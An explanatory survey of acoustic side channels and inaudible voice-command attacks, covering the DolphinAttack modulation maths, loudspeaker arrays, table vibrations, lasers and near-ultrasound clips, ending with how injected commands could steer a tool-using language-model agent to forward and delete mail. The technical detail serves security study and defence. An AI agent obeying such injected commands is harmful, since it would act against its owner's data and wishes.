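| | Jetson Nano | 17 | 6% | 85.6% |

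The sound clearly depends on the network. But in every task the attacker chose from a list. Accuracy fell by about half or more when the victim's exact network was missing from the training recordings. Arefin and Serwadda say they do not know how the method would perform on a network unlike any in the list. As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have recovered an unknown network's layers or weights from sound alone.

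The neural-network classifier's accuracy at identifying a known network also fell with distance. For the set of varied colour photographs, it dropped from 85.5% at 10 cm to 49% at 120 cm. This was the steepest drop among the four image sets, whose average fell from about 72% to 53%. Even at 120 cm, accuracy was well above the 10% expected from guessing, but the case was open and the computer was running no other user programs.

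It is also unclear what the microphone picked up. Arefin and Serwadda suggest coil whine, squealing capacitors, the power supply and parts expanding as they warm, but they did not separate these sources. They report that one network produced sounds at 35, 58 and 70 kHz, though these frequencies may be wrong. They assumed the recorder took 187,500 samples a second, but that is the speed of its converter's clock, and converters of this kind need about six clock cycles per sample. The true rate would then be about 31,000 samples a second, which can faithfully record sound only up to about 16 kHz. The recorder did respond to an ultrasonic test source, but a recorder that samples too slowly also registers ultrasound, at a false lower frequency. The accuracy figures hold either way, since the classifiers only had to tell recordings apart. If the real tones were low, an ordinary phone might also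 have been able to record them.

Another doubt about the Jetson results is that the sound may have come from the computer's main processor and not the GPU. The researchers converted the networks to run in TensorFlow Lite, which normally uses the main processor unless the user sets it up otherwise.

Fan noise reveals less detail. Fans respond to temperature, which takes seconds to change, so their noise follows the overall workload and not the individual layers. It can still be useful to an attacker. *SoK* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on acoustic leaks, includes a study of data centres shared by several companies. The attacker there listens to other tenants' servers to judge when an extra load would overwhelm the power supply.

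A Manifund funding proposal, *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, includes plans to record GPUs with microphones, one of them ultrasonic, to tell what kind of work they are doing.

### What a microphone could follow in principle

The calculation below uses typical numbers, and nobody has tested it on a real system. Suppose a graphics card runs a language model with 8 billion weights in 32 layers and generates 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. A phone records the card's sound at 48,000 samples a second, which captures frequencies up to 24 kHz.

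Each token takes 20 milliseconds, or 960 of the phone's samples, and each layer takes about 0.6 milliseconds, or 30 samples. The RTX 4090, at its clock frequency of 2,565 MHz, goes through about 53,000 clock cycles during a single sample. The phone could therefore pick up the rhythm of tokens and perhaps of layers, but not individual operations, which would be averaged together.

The rhythm could appear in the sound as amplitude modulation. If one of the card's coils whines at 15 kHz and rises and falls slightly in volume with every layer, the 1,600 layers a second would produce sidebands at 13.4 and 16.6 kHz, above most fan noise. The pauses between tokens would add sidebands 50 Hz from the whine. Dividing 1,600 by 50 gives the number of layers in the model, 32. Counting the tokens would also give the length of the model's answer, which the user may want to keep private.

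Finer details of the architecture would be harder to get. One sample lasts about 21 microseconds, or 3% of a layer's duration, so a single recording would time each layer only roughly. Averaging over many tokens would sharpen the estimate if the layers kept the same timing each time.

The weights look out of reach. The model uses all 8 billion of them for every token, so each sample would mix the effects of about 8 million weights. Correlation analysis could not easily separate them, because it works only when one guessed value makes a measurable difference to the signal. At 16 bits each, the weights also total 128 billion bits. The RSA attack took up to an hour to find a 2,048-bit prime, and at that pace recovering the weights would take about 7,000 years. That attack also depended on inputs that made the program repeat one tiny difference thousands of times, and no one has published an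 acoustic equivalent for a neural network.

Even the rhythm would be less clear on a busy server. Servers usually generate answers for many users at once, with each step of the model producing a token for every user, so an eavesdropper could not tell from the sound whose answer was growing. Several GPUs in the same case would also whine together, and the eavesdropper would have to separate them by position or pitch, as Genkin and colleagues did with neighbouring computers.

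## Inaudible voice commands up to DolphinAttack, 2013–2017

The first attacks in this line of work used radio waves, rather than sound, to send false audio into devices. A microphone's output is only about a thousandth of a volt, and the short conductor that carries it to an amplifier also picks up radio waves. The waves add their own voltage, and the device treats the total as sound.

### Radio waves in the wiring

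In *Ghost Talk*, Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013) used radio signals to inject false audio into two webcams and a Bluetooth headset. Their transmitter put out less than 0.1 W and worked from up to 1 to 2 m away. On a standard 0-to-1 measure of speech intelligibility, the injected audio averaged 0.72 and ordinary sound 0.69. The radio signal may have had an advantage because it bypasses the microphone's moving part and its mechanical limits.

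In one test the team called a bank's automated phone line and injected the tones that phone keys make to enter a credit card number and postcode, which gave them access to the card's account information. In another, they injected a recorded reading of Poe's *The Raven* into a phone call. The person at the other end heard the poem clearly, with the real caller's voice in the background.

Heart pacemakers and defibrillators sense similarly weak signals through long wires. In open air, the team stopped these devices from pacing by sending false signals from about 0.7 to 1.6 m away. With the wire tips in salt water, which imitates the body, the range fell to 5 cm or less.

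Lopes Esteves and Kasmi, two researchers at ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, then used radio waves to attack voice assistants in *Injection de commandes vocales sur ordiphone* (2015). The attack relied on the headphone cable, which acts as a phone's FM radio antenna. Inside a shielded cage, the researchers transmitted a radio wave whose strength followed a spoken command, and the phone registered the command as speech from the headset's microphone. If the assistant was not already listening for its wake word, a different radio signal could imitate a long press on the headset's button, which starts the assistant.

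The attack needed a field of 25 to 30 volts per metre around the phone, roughly the limit that guidelines recommend for human health. It also needed headphones to be plugged into the phone. A later study by the same researchers, *Remote and Silent Voice Command Injection on a Smartphone through Conducted IEMI*, removed the need for headphones and sent commands along the mains supply or a USB cable.

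### Commands that sound like noise

Other researchers used ordinary loudspeakers and looked for sounds that speech software would recognise but a person would not understand. Speech software usually cuts a recording into short slices and reduces each slice to a few numbers that summarise its mix of frequencies, most commonly mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). Quite different sounds can produce nearly the same numbers, and some of those sounds do not resemble speech to a person.

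Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Cocaine Noodles*, investigated whether attackers could exploit the gap between human and machine speech recognition. Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, tested commands that listeners could not understand but devices obeyed. They considered both an attacker who knows the speech system's internal workings and one who can only play sounds to it and observe its output.

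People can still hear these commands, so an owner in the room may become suspicious. A listener who cannot write down a garbled command may still have understood part of it. Lepori and Firestone (2020) argued that much of what people perceive is hard to put into words, which can make comparisons between human and machine hearing misleading.

A later variant hid the command inside normal speech or music by gradually changing the recording until the software transcribed it as something else. Hackaday (2018) described an attempt to play such recordings to a Google Pixel phone in a noisy place, in which the phone picked up only the phrase that people could hear.

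### BackDoor and the shadow in the microphone

Ultrasonic commands don't make a device's owner suspicious, because people can't hear them, but something inside the device must convert them to audible frequencies. In June 2017, *BackDoor* (Roy, Hassanieh and Roy Choudhury, 2017) showed that the microphone does this itself. The researchers played tones at 40 kHz and 50 kHz together. Both are inaudible, and the microphone's filter blocks both, but the recording contained a tone at 10 kHz, the difference between them, which the researchers called a shadow.

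The shadow is a product of microphone nonlinearity. An ideal microphone circuit would multiply its input by a constant. A real one also adds a little of the input's square, and squaring a sum of two tones multiplies them together:

2 cos(A) cos(B) = cos(A − B) + cos(A + B)

For these two tones, the product contains 10 kHz and 90 kHz, and squaring each tone alone adds 80 and 100 kHz. Only the 10 kHz tone is below the filter's 24 kHz cutoff. Roy and colleagues found shadows in recordings from phones, a smartwatch, a laptop, a video camera and hearing aids, so the distortion was not limited to one model.

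The researchers sent data to a phone at 4,000 bits a second from 1 m and 1,000 from 2 m, and they jammed hidden microphones, but they did not try to command voice assistants. Jamming works partly because a microphone lowers its sensitivity when it receives loud sound, including ultrasound, which leaves voices in the room too faint to use. At distances up to 3.5 m, human listeners and a speech recogniser understood less than 15% of the words in jammed recordings. Audible noise would have to be about as loud as a jackhammer to have the same effect. The researchers warned that robbers could use such a device to stop people from calling the emergency services.

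The team's first idea for sending data was to amplitude-modulate a single ultrasonic tone. This failed because loudspeakers distort too, turning some of the ultrasound into audible sound before it reaches any microphone. The team instead played two signals of constant strength from separate loudspeakers, so that they mixed only inside the microphone. Seven listeners, sitting 1 to 3 m away, rated the loudness from 0 to 10. They gave every ultrasonic signal a zero except the amplitude-modulated ones, which reached 0.68 at the loudest setting.

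### How squaring recovers a voice

DolphinAttack, which Guoming Zhang and colleagues at Zhejiang University in China published two months later, did use amplitude modulation, from a single loudspeaker. The microphone's output is approximately

out(t) = a·s(t) + b·s(t)²

where s(t) is the incoming sound, a is the normal amplification and b is the strength of the distortion. The attacker plays

s(t) = (1 + m(t)) cos(2πft)

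with the spoken command m(t) riding on a carrier at an ultrasonic frequency f. The term a·s(t) contains only ultrasound, so the filter removes it. For the other term, the identity cos²x = ½ + ½ cos 2x gives

s(t)² = ½(1 + m(t))² + ½(1 + m(t))² cos(4πft)

The part with the cosine sits around 2f, even higher than the original, and the filter removes that as well. Multiplying out what remains, with b in front, leaves

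b/2 + b·m(t) + (b/2)·m(t)²

The constant b/2 makes no sound. The middle term is the command at its original frequencies, so the filter passes it as it would ordinary speech. The last term is distortion.

The 1 in the attacker's signal is essential because it means the carrier is always present. Roy and colleagues considered a version without it, in which the message multiplied the carrier. Squaring that signal gives m(t)² but no m(t), so a tone comes out at twice its frequency and speech would come out scrambled.

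Suppose the command is a plain 400 Hz tone, m(t) = d cos(2π·400t), on a 25 kHz carrier. The number d, between 0 and 1, is the modulation depth, or how strongly the tone varies the carrier. Three frequencies reach the microphone:

| Frequency | Strength | After squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 24.6 kHz | d/2 | 400 Hz from the carrier, with strength b·d in total |
| 25 kHz | 1 | 800 Hz from the two outer tones, with strength b·d²/4 |
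| 25.4 kHz | d/2 | several tones between 49.2 and 50.8 kHz, which the filter removes |

The audible tones are again at the differences between the transmitted frequencies. The carrier is 400 Hz from each of its neighbours, which produces the wanted 400 Hz tone, and the neighbours are 800 Hz apart, which produces an unwanted 800 Hz tone. The unwanted tone is d/4 times as strong as the wanted one, where d is the modulation depth, so it is a quarter as strong at full depth and an eighth as strong at half depth. Deeper modulation makes the command louder but also more distorted.

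Real circuits don't follow this formula exactly. When Zhang and colleagues played a modulated 400 Hz tone to a Nexus 7 tablet, its recording also contained tones at 800 Hz, 1,200 Hz and above. With carriers below 23 kHz, the tones at 800 and 1,200 Hz were stronger than the one at 400 Hz. Squaring alone cannot produce a 1,200 Hz tone from this signal or make the 800 Hz tone stronger than the 400 Hz one, so the audio circuits must distort the signal in other ways too. When the extra tones were too strong, the tablet stopped recognising commands.

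Squaring also limits the range. If the ultrasound reaching the microphone is half as strong, the recovered voice is only a quarter as strong. The strength of the recovered command therefore falls with the square of the distance, while that of an ordinary voice is inversely proportional to distance.

Foo Kune and colleagues, including Wenyuan Xu of the DolphinAttack team, had used the same equations in 2013 to explain how an amplifier turns a radio signal back into sound. Zhang and colleagues still had to test whether microphones do the same with ultrasound. They measured the output of a MEMS microphone and an older type taken from a headphone before it reached any separate amplifier. Both microphones converted modulated ultrasound into an audible tone.

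Speech contains many tones at once, so the team also compared recordings of the word "Hey". They used a standard measure of how far a recording's MFCCs are from the original's. Speech software can usually recognise recordings that score below 8. A phone's recording of the word scored 3.1 when it was played through an ordinary loudspeaker and 7.6, just under the limit, when it was sent by ultrasound.

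### Sixteen devices

Zhang and colleagues posted their paper online on 31 August 2017. They had attacked 16 device models and seven speech systems, including Siri, Google Now, Alexa, Microsoft's Cortana, Samsung's S Voice and Huawei's HiVoice. Most of the tests used laboratory equipment on a table, in a room about as noisy as an office. The researchers tried to make phones and the Apple Watch dial a number, an iPad start a FaceTime call, a MacBook and the Nexus 7 open a web page, and a Windows laptop switch on airplane mode. They gave an Amazon Echo the command "open the back door" and an Audi Q3 a navigation command in Chinese.

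The researchers counted an attempt as successful only if the device transcribed every word correctly. They measured the loudspeaker's maximum distance separately for waking the assistant and for giving it a command after they had started it by hand.

| Device | Furthest command (cm) | Furthest wake-up (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | 175 | 110 |
| Amazon Echo | 165 | 165 |
| Apple Watch | 111 | 164 |
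| iPad mini 4 | 92 | 51 |
| Nexus 7 tablet | 88 | 87 |
| ThinkPad T440p laptop | 58 | 8 |
| Galaxy S6 edge | 36 | 56 |
| MacBook | 31 | no wake word |
| iPhone SE | 30 | 25 |
| iPhone 7 Plus | 18 | 12 |
| Huawei Honor 7 | 13 | 14 |
| Audi Q3 | 10 | no wake word |
| iPhone 5s | 7.5 | 10 |
| Nexus 5X | 6 | 11 |
| iPhone 6s | 4 | 12 |
| iPhone 6 Plus | failed | 2 |

A complete attack has to both activate the assistant and give it a command, so its range is the shorter of the two distances. Only the Echo, the Apple Watch and the iPhone 4s allowed a complete attack from more than a metre. Half of the models took commands only from 30 cm or less, or not at all. The paper's text reports success on all the hardware, but its results list the iPhone 6 Plus as never obeying a command.

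Siri responded to commands from 175 cm away on one iPhone but only 4 cm on another. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the range depends mostly on the microphone and the circuits behind it. A second iPhone SE gave similar results to the first, with commands working from 21 cm. This supports the team's assumption that an attacker could prepare using another phone of the same model. The distances are not strictly comparable between devices because the commands differed, and software tends to recognise a short, common phrase more easily than a string of digits.

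The loudness of the ultrasound explains the attack distances fairly well. The laboratory loudspeaker produced 125 decibels at 10 cm. The Galaxy S6 edge needed about 114 decibels to recognise the dialling command every time, and the Apple Watch about 106. Sound loses 6 decibels with each doubling of distance, so the level should fall to those values at about 36 cm and 87 cm. The measured limits were 36 cm and 111 cm. By the same calculation, attacking the Galaxy from 10 m would take a loudspeaker almost 800 times as powerful, even ignoring absorption by the air.

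The researchers also built a portable version around a smartphone. The phone's own loudspeaker could switch an Apple Watch to airplane mode from 2 cm away. Less than $3 of extra parts increased the range to 27 cm, enough for an attacker standing next to the victim in a queue.

Giechaskiel and Rasmussen note that a Princeton team was working on the same idea at the same time. In *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), Song and Mittal reported that their commands always worked on an Android phone at 3 m and worked 80% of the time on an Amazon Echo at 2 m. These distances were greater than Zhang and colleagues had managed, and later teams extended the range to many metres.

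### Getting past the wake word

Siri, unlike Alexa, was supposed to wake only for its owner's voice. Zhang and colleagues proposed two ways to bypass this restriction, depending on how much information the attacker had.

An attacker who has stolen a phone but never heard its owner speak can try many synthetic voices, hoping that one is similar enough to the owner's to wake the assistant. The team trained Siri on an iPhone 4s with one synthetic voice and then tried 89 others. Of these, 35 (39%) woke Siri, and all 89 could give it a command once it was awake.

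An attacker who has recorded the owner saying other things can cut out the right sounds and join them together. For example, the "Hey" in "Hey Siri" can come from "he" and "cake". The team made one spliced version from single words and another from short phrases, and both woke the phone.

In both experiments the "owner" was also a computer voice, so the tests did not measure whether a synthetic voice would pass for a particular person 39% of the time.

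### Noise and language

The team played recorded background sounds to an Apple Watch to imitate three places, and measured how often the watch recognised ultrasonic commands.

| Place | Noise (decibels) | "Hey Siri" | "Turn on airplane mode" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 55–65 | 100% | 100% |
| Café | 65–75 | 100% | 80% |
| Street | 75–85 | 90% | 30% |

Recognition dropped more for the longer phrase because a mistake in any word could spoil it. On the street, an attacker needs the watch to wake and then carry out the command. If the two are independent, this works about 27% of the time (0.9 × 0.3). The attacker can try again, but each attempt gives the victim another chance to notice.

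Language made little difference. The researchers played "Hey Siri" and two commands ten times each in English, Chinese, German, French and Spanish, with the loudspeaker 20 cm from the watch. The wake word worked every time. The command to dial a number succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts and the airplane-mode command in 49 of 50. The attack does not depend on a particular language, since the microphone reproduces whatever sound the attacker chose.

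### What a victim might notice

A phone that obeys an inaudible command may light up, speak a reply or show a call in progress, and anyone near enough to see or hear it would know something was wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that an attacker could first command the device to dim its screen and lower its volume. But the device has to wake to obey those commands, and it may respond to them too. The most plausible victims are therefore people who are not paying attention to the device, such as someone whose phone is face down on a desk or whose Echo is in an empty room. The researchers did not test whether unsuspecting owners would notice.

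DolphinAttack does not report a listening test. The attack relied on keeping its signal above 20 kHz to stay inaudible, but distortion in the loudspeaker can make ultrasound audible, as listeners in the BackDoor study found. During the portable tests, carriers at 20 and 21 kHz produced a sound like crickets because part of the signal fell below 20 kHz. It remains unclear whether anyone could hear the laboratory loudspeaker at 125 decibels. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen list distortion in air and loudspeakers among the open problems for attackers who want more range.

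The set-up also favoured the attacker because the device's most susceptible microphone faced the loudspeaker directly, at the same height, with nothing in between. A phone in a pocket would receive less ultrasound because the cloth would absorb some of it.

A device may also recognise a command without carrying it out. The Echo correctly transcribed "open the back door", but Zhang and colleagues do not report that a lock opened. An attacker's options depend on what the owner has connected to the assistant and whether the device asks for confirmation. Lopes Esteves and Kasmi had already noted that phones often allowed calls by voice while locked. On such phones, an attacker can place a call without the owner's passcode and then listen to the room, which makes this a more realistic threat than most.

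### Reaction

USSLab, the Zhejiang laboratory behind the attack, lists coverage by WIRED, the BBC and MIT Technology Review. Slashdot's *Hackers Can Take Control of Siri and Alexa By Whispering To Them*, a repost of a Fast Company story, repeated the most alarming examples, including the back door and the Audi. That autumn, Zhang and colleagues won a Best Paper award at CCS, a leading security conference. Roy and colleagues had won one for BackDoor at MobiSys in June.

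The attack works because the microphone hardware converts the ultrasonic signal to normal speech frequencies, so the software has no obvious basis for rejecting the command. Boing Boing (2017) wrongly attributed the attack to designers who had deliberately built software to recognise ultrasonic commands, because devices use ultrasound to find one another.

This also made the problem hard for manufacturers to fix, because they could update an assistant but not replace the microphones in phones people already owned. The iPhone 6 Plus resisted the attack almost completely, but Apple probably had not designed it to do so, because two later models, the 6s and the 7 Plus, obeyed ultrasonic commands. Zhang and colleagues proposed changes to both hardware and software.

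Apple, Google and Samsung had known about silent commands since at least 2015. Lopes Esteves and Kasmi thanked all three for responding quickly to their headphone attack and agreeing to its publication. The researchers recommended that manufacturers turn voice control off by default and let owners choose more precisely what it could do.

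## Voice attacks at longer range and through other media, 2018–2026

The longest-range complete attack in the DolphinAttack tests worked on an Amazon Echo from 165 cm away. A louder ultrasonic speaker would have carried the command further, but people nearby would have started to hear it.

### Why louder ultrasound becomes audible

The BackDoor study had found that loudspeakers distort strong ultrasound much as microphones do. A loudspeaker that plays a command m(t) on an ultrasonic carrier therefore also gives off m(t) faintly at its normal pitch. Doubling the strength of the ultrasound makes this leak four times as strong.

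In 2018 the BackDoor researchers, joined by Sheng Shen, tackled the problem in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, which has the same main title as Song and Mittal's 2017 paper. Five volunteers walked to marked places in the team's building, where they could hear the leak from an ultrasonic speaker and noted how loud it seemed. According to Roy and colleagues, Song and Mittal's attack had reached 3 m only by becoming partly audible.

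### One voice from 61 loudspeakers

A loudspeaker distorts only the signal it plays, while a microphone distorts the sum of all the signals that reach it. Roy and colleagues used this difference to keep the command hidden until it reached the microphone.

An attacker can split the signal between two loudspeakers so that neither leaks the voice command m(t). One plays only the carrier, cos(2πft), which leaks nothing audible. The other plays m(t) cos(2πft), which leaks only m(t)², a scrambled form of the command. In the air the two sounds add up to (1 + m(t)) cos(2πft), the same signal as in DolphinAttack, and the microphone recovers the command from it.

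At high power, people could still hear the scrambled sound. Roy and colleagues therefore split the voice into frequency bands and played each band from different loudspeakers. Squaring mixes only the frequencies that pass through the same loudspeaker, so narrow bands leave fewer and weaker by-products. They also argue that much of what remains falls at very low frequencies, where human hearing is least sensitive. They calculated which bands would keep the total leak as far as possible below the threshold of hearing at every frequency.

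The array had 61 small loudspeakers, about half of which played only the carrier. Dividing the voice signal into six slices reduced the leak from almost 5 decibels above the threshold of hearing to 5 to 10 decibels below it.

At 6 watts, the array woke an Amazon Echo half the time from about 24 feet (7.3 m). The maximum wake distance was 27 feet (8.2 m) for Siri on an iPhone 5s and 30 feet (9.1 m) for Samsung's S Voice. Whole commands worked at slightly shorter distances. The phones normally wake only for their owner's voice, and the researchers assumed that the attacker could already imitate it.

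The attack also worked from outside a house with open windows, but failed when the doors and windows were closed. Roy and colleagues thought a stronger amplifier might overcome this. They left open whether very strong ultrasound would become audible in some other way, for instance through distortion in the listener's ear.

The power needed rises steeply with distance. Sound spreads out as it travels, and for that reason alone reaching 20 m would take about 45 watts instead of 6. Air also absorbs ultrasound at the team's 40 kHz, by very roughly 1 decibel per metre. Over the additional 12.7 m, this multiplies the power needed by nearly 20, to something like 800 watts. Each loudspeaker would also leak more audible sound. Later researchers mostly looked for other ways to reach the microphone.

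### Through the table

In *SurfingAttack*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020) used ultrasound to send voice commands to a phone through the table it lay on. They fixed a small vibrating disc to the underside of the table. The vibrations spread as guided waves, which the tabletop's upper and lower surfaces keep inside the material. These waves pass into the body of the phone and reach its microphone, where nonlinearity turns them into a voice as before.

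To check that the sound was not travelling through the air, the researchers blocked a phone's microphone opening with cotton and tape. This stopped an airborne ultrasonic attack that had worked on the phone before, but the attack through the table still succeeded.

The material of the table matters a great deal. When sound meets a boundary between two materials, the share of its energy that crosses is

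T = 4Z₁Z₂ / (Z₁ + Z₂)²

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the acoustic impedances of the two materials, meaning the density of each multiplied by the speed of sound in it. If the impedances are equal, all of the energy crosses, and if one is ten times the other, a third does. Yan and colleagues calculated that a glass table passes 94% or more of the energy to a phone with a glass body, while MDF, a board made from wood fibres, passes 31% to 46%. From air into glass the figure is only about 0.01%, which helps explain why the airborne attack failed at closed windows.

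The attack succeeded on 15 of 17 phones, 11 running Google Assistant and 4 running Siri. It worked along the full length of a glass table (85 cm), a steel sheet (95 cm) and an aluminium strip 30 feet (9.1 m) long. On the strip, a Google Pixel carried out the command on every attempt at 1.5 watts, a quarter of the power that Roy and colleagues had used in air. The limit was about 50 cm on MDF, and the attack failed on a plastic table.

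The nine-metre range on aluminium overstates how far the method would work on most tables. The strip was 15 cm wide, so the waves spread sideways much less than they would across a real tabletop, and people rarely put their phones on long bare metal surfaces. The half-metre range on MDF is closer to what an ordinary desk would allow, and it is still enough to reach a phone lying near its owner's keyboard.

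The attack failed on two phones, a Huawei Mate 9 and a Samsung Galaxy Note 10+, both with curved backs. It still failed on the Samsung after the team installed the same operating system on it and on a Xiaomi phone that was vulnerable, so the researchers attributed the failure to the structure and materials of the Samsung's body. The attack also could not reach the microphones of an Amazon Echo or a Google Home. A tablecloth with a non-woven backing stopped it, but three sheets of paper and most phone cases did not.

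Room noise made less difference than it had with DolphinAttack because the waves travel inside the table. With recorded restaurant noise of 75 to 85 decibels, the Pixel recognized "Read my message" in 80% of attempts from 30 cm. In similar noise, an Apple Watch in the DolphinAttack tests had recognized an airplane-mode command 30% of the time, although the devices and phrases differed.

The researchers also made the attack interactive. They commanded the phone to turn its volume down and picked up the assistant's quiet replies with a recorder hidden under the table. This let them have a phone read out a security code received by text message and place a call in which a synthetic voice spoke for the owner. Five volunteers who were not looking at their screens did not notice the phone being controlled. In a quiet laboratory, the replies fell to the level of the background noise about 50 cm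 from the phone, and closer to it at the lowest volume setting.

An attacker would need to visit the table beforehand and have a copy of the owner's voice for the wake word. Owners could stop an assistant from giving out personal information while the phone was locked. Google had replaced its voice-unlock feature for phones in March 2019, but Yan and colleagues say people often left personal results switched on.

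### Light on the microphone

Microphones also respond to light. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues (2020) pointed a laser at a microphone and varied the laser's brightness in step with a sound. When the brightness followed a 1 kHz tone, the microphone output a clean 1 kHz tone. The attack does not need the squaring that ultrasonic commands depend on, because the microphone responds to the brightness directly.

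The team opened a microphone to find out why. The strongest signal came when the laser hit the small chip that reads the membrane's movement. Light produces an electric current there (the photoelectric effect), and less than 0.1 milliwatts drove the microphone to its maximum. After the researchers covered the chip with opaque resin, light on the chip had no effect, but light on the membrane still produced a signal. They suspected that the light was making the membrane vibrate (the photoacoustic effect). A later poster on *Light Commands* reports preliminary evidence that several photoelectric and photoacoustic effects combine.

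The researchers tested seventeen systems, including speakers, phones, a thermostat and a camera. An attack counted as successful only if the device recognized each of four commands three times in a row. The commands included buying a laser pointer and opening a garage door. The table gives some of the results. They measured the minimum power at 30 cm, and a plus sign means the corridor ended before the attack failed.

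| Device | Minimum power (mW) | Distance at 60 mW (m) | Distance at 5 mW (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Home | 0.5 | 50+ | 110+ |
| EcoBee 4 thermostat | 1.7 | 50+ | 70 |
| Echo Plus (1st generation) | 2.4 | 50+ | 110+ |
| Amazon Echo | 25 | 50+ | not tested |
| iPhone XR | 21 | 10 | not tested |
| iPad (6th generation) | 27 | 20 | not tested |
| Google Pixel 2 | 46 | 5 | not tested |
| Samsung Galaxy S9 | 60 | 5 | not tested |

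The laser reached about 15 times as far as Roy and colleagues' loudspeakers with less than a thousandth of the power, because a focused beam spreads very little and air absorbs almost none of it. It used 5 milliwatts, the legal limit for a consumer laser pointer in the United States. Light also passes through closed windows, and the team controlled a device in one building from another.

Phones were harder targets than smart speakers, partly because they needed more power. At close range the iPhone XR accepted commands at slightly lower power than the Echo, but its maximum range was 10 m, compared with at least 50 m for the Echo. The size and depth of the microphone opening may explain this difference, because the spot of light grows with distance and becomes harder to aim. The phone tests also assumed a copy of the owner's voice, whereas smart speakers accepted commands from anyone by default.

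The attacker must have a direct view of the microphone, so turning a speaker away from the window can prevent the attack. In the long-distance tests, the target stood still on a tripod and the researchers aimed by hand. An owner might notice a bright spot on the device unless the laser is infrared. The same line of sight lets the attacker watch the device's lights to see whether it has accepted a command.

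Sugawara and colleagues found that an attacker could open smart locks on front doors, and locate, unlock and start some cars linked to a Google account. Some services required a PIN but allowed unlimited guesses. The team warned the manufacturers before making the work public in November 2019.

### Ordinary loudspeakers, over the internet

All of these attackers had to bring equipment near the victim or point it at the victim's home. Xia, Chen and Xu (2023), in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)*, removed that requirement by using a loudspeaker the victim already owned. They write that earlier inaudible attacks required the attacker to be close, and that earlier remote attacks were audible.

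NUIT commands lie between 16 and 20 kHz, just below the usual limit of human hearing. Ordinary loudspeakers and audio files can reproduce these frequencies, and microphone nonlinearity again shifts the command into the speech range. The attacker hides the command in a sound clip, which the victim's own equipment plays. In *The NUIT Attack Uses Near-Ultrasound Audio to Silently Command Your Voice Assistant*, the technology site Hackster lists YouTube videos, streamed music, phone calls and Zoom meetings as possible carriers.

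The *NUIT* project page describes two versions of the attack. In the first, a phone plays the clip and its own assistant carries out the command. In the second, one device plays the clip to command another, so a video on a smart TV could control a nearby phone. The attack targeted Siri, Google Assistant, Alexa and Cortana.

Commands at 16 or 17 kHz are less reliably inaudible than those at 40 kHz. Hearing at high frequencies declines with age, and many children and young adults can hear a loud tone at 16 or 17 kHz, so a teenager might notice a clip that a parent doesn't.

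Near-ultrasound is also an unreliable way to deliver a message. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sirens' Whisper*, note that consumer audio equipment responds weakly and unevenly above 17 kHz. The wavelength at these frequencies is about 2 cm, so moving a phone slightly, or turning it, can change what the microphone receives. An attacker who publishes a video cannot control where viewers put their phones, but the video can reach thousands of viewers, and the attacker may need only a few of them to have a phone in the right place.

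### Changing what the user said

*MetaGuardian* (Ning, Wang and Tang, 2025) describes VRIFLE as an attack that hides small disturbances in the user's own commands rather than delivering a complete command. While the user speaks normally, ultrasound adds a signal to the recording that causes the software to transcribe something else. The idea is the same as hiding a command in music, except that the mixture is never audible because it forms only in the microphone, through its distortion.

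This approach should get past a check of the speaker's voice, one of the attacker's main problems, because the real owner has spoken the wake word. The owner also expects the assistant to respond at that moment, so a lit screen or a spoken reply would not seem strange unless the words were wrong.

However, the attacker has to act while the user is speaking and must predict how the ultrasound will come out of the victim's microphone. VRIFLE uses a model of that distortion in its search for a suitable disturbance, which Ling and colleagues say requires substantial additional training. They also note that such attacks aim at short commands or changes to a transcript and do not deliver long passages accurately.

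### Correcting for the solid

In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) returned to vibrations sent through a table and studied how the table distorts them. In a thin plate, a wave's speed depends on its frequency, an effect called dispersion. The speed rises roughly with the square root of the frequency, so the higher-frequency parts of a command arrive before the lower ones and the command spreads out in time.

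SUAD's hidden device first estimates the phone's distance from the slightly different times at which the sound of the phone being put down reaches its microphones. Software then generates a command with the opposite of the table's distortion, so that passing through the table restores the speech. The software also copies the owner's voice from a recording of about five seconds to pass the assistant's voice check.

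Across six smartphones, the attack woke the assistant with median success rates above 89.8%. The correction's contribution to this result is harder to judge. Liu and colleagues fault SurfingAttack for neglecting the distortion, but that attack, by Yan and colleagues, already used a wave type and signal that limit dispersion, and its commands worked every time along 9.1 m of aluminium. The correction should matter more for a thick or unfamiliar table, where an attacker cannot choose the signal in advance.

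### The attacks compared

The table applies the four questions from the first section to the six attacks.

| Attack | Access needed | Distance | Knowledge needed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Array of loudspeakers (2018) | Open air between array and device | 7.3 m to an Echo, up to 9.1 m to phones | Owner's voice, for phones | Wakes the assistant and gives commands |
| Vibration through a table (2020) | Device hidden under the table | 9.1 m on an aluminium strip, about 0.5 m on MDF | Phone model, owner's voice | Reads out messages, makes calls |
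| Laser (2020) | Direct view of the microphone | 110 m or more to some speakers, 5–20 m to phones and tablets | Device model, and owner's voice for phones | Orders goods, opens doors, starts cars |
| Near-ultrasound (2023) | Victim plays a sound clip | Attacker can be anywhere, with a loudspeaker near the victim's device | Which assistant the victim uses | Gives commands to the same or another device |
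| Disturbance of the user's speech (VRIFLE) | Ultrasound at the microphone while the user speaks | Within reach of the ultrasound | How the microphone distorts ultrasound | Changes the transcript of a command |
| Corrected vibration (2025) | Device hidden under the table | Across a tabletop | Short recording of the owner, properties of the table | Wakes assistants on phones |

The laser has the longest range, but a longer range does not make an attack easier. An attacker has to visit the room beforehand to put a device under a table, and needs a clear view and a steady aim to use a laser. The sound clip requires none of this, so of the six it would be the easiest to use against many people at once.

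### When the listener is a language model

The assistants of 2017 matched a short phrase to one of a fixed set of functions. A large language model can accept a plain-language instruction of several sentences and work out the steps itself. If it can operate other programs, called tools, it may be able to search a mailbox, send what it finds to someone else and delete the message afterwards. An attacker who injects a command could therefore use any action the owner has allowed the model to take, rather than a single function.

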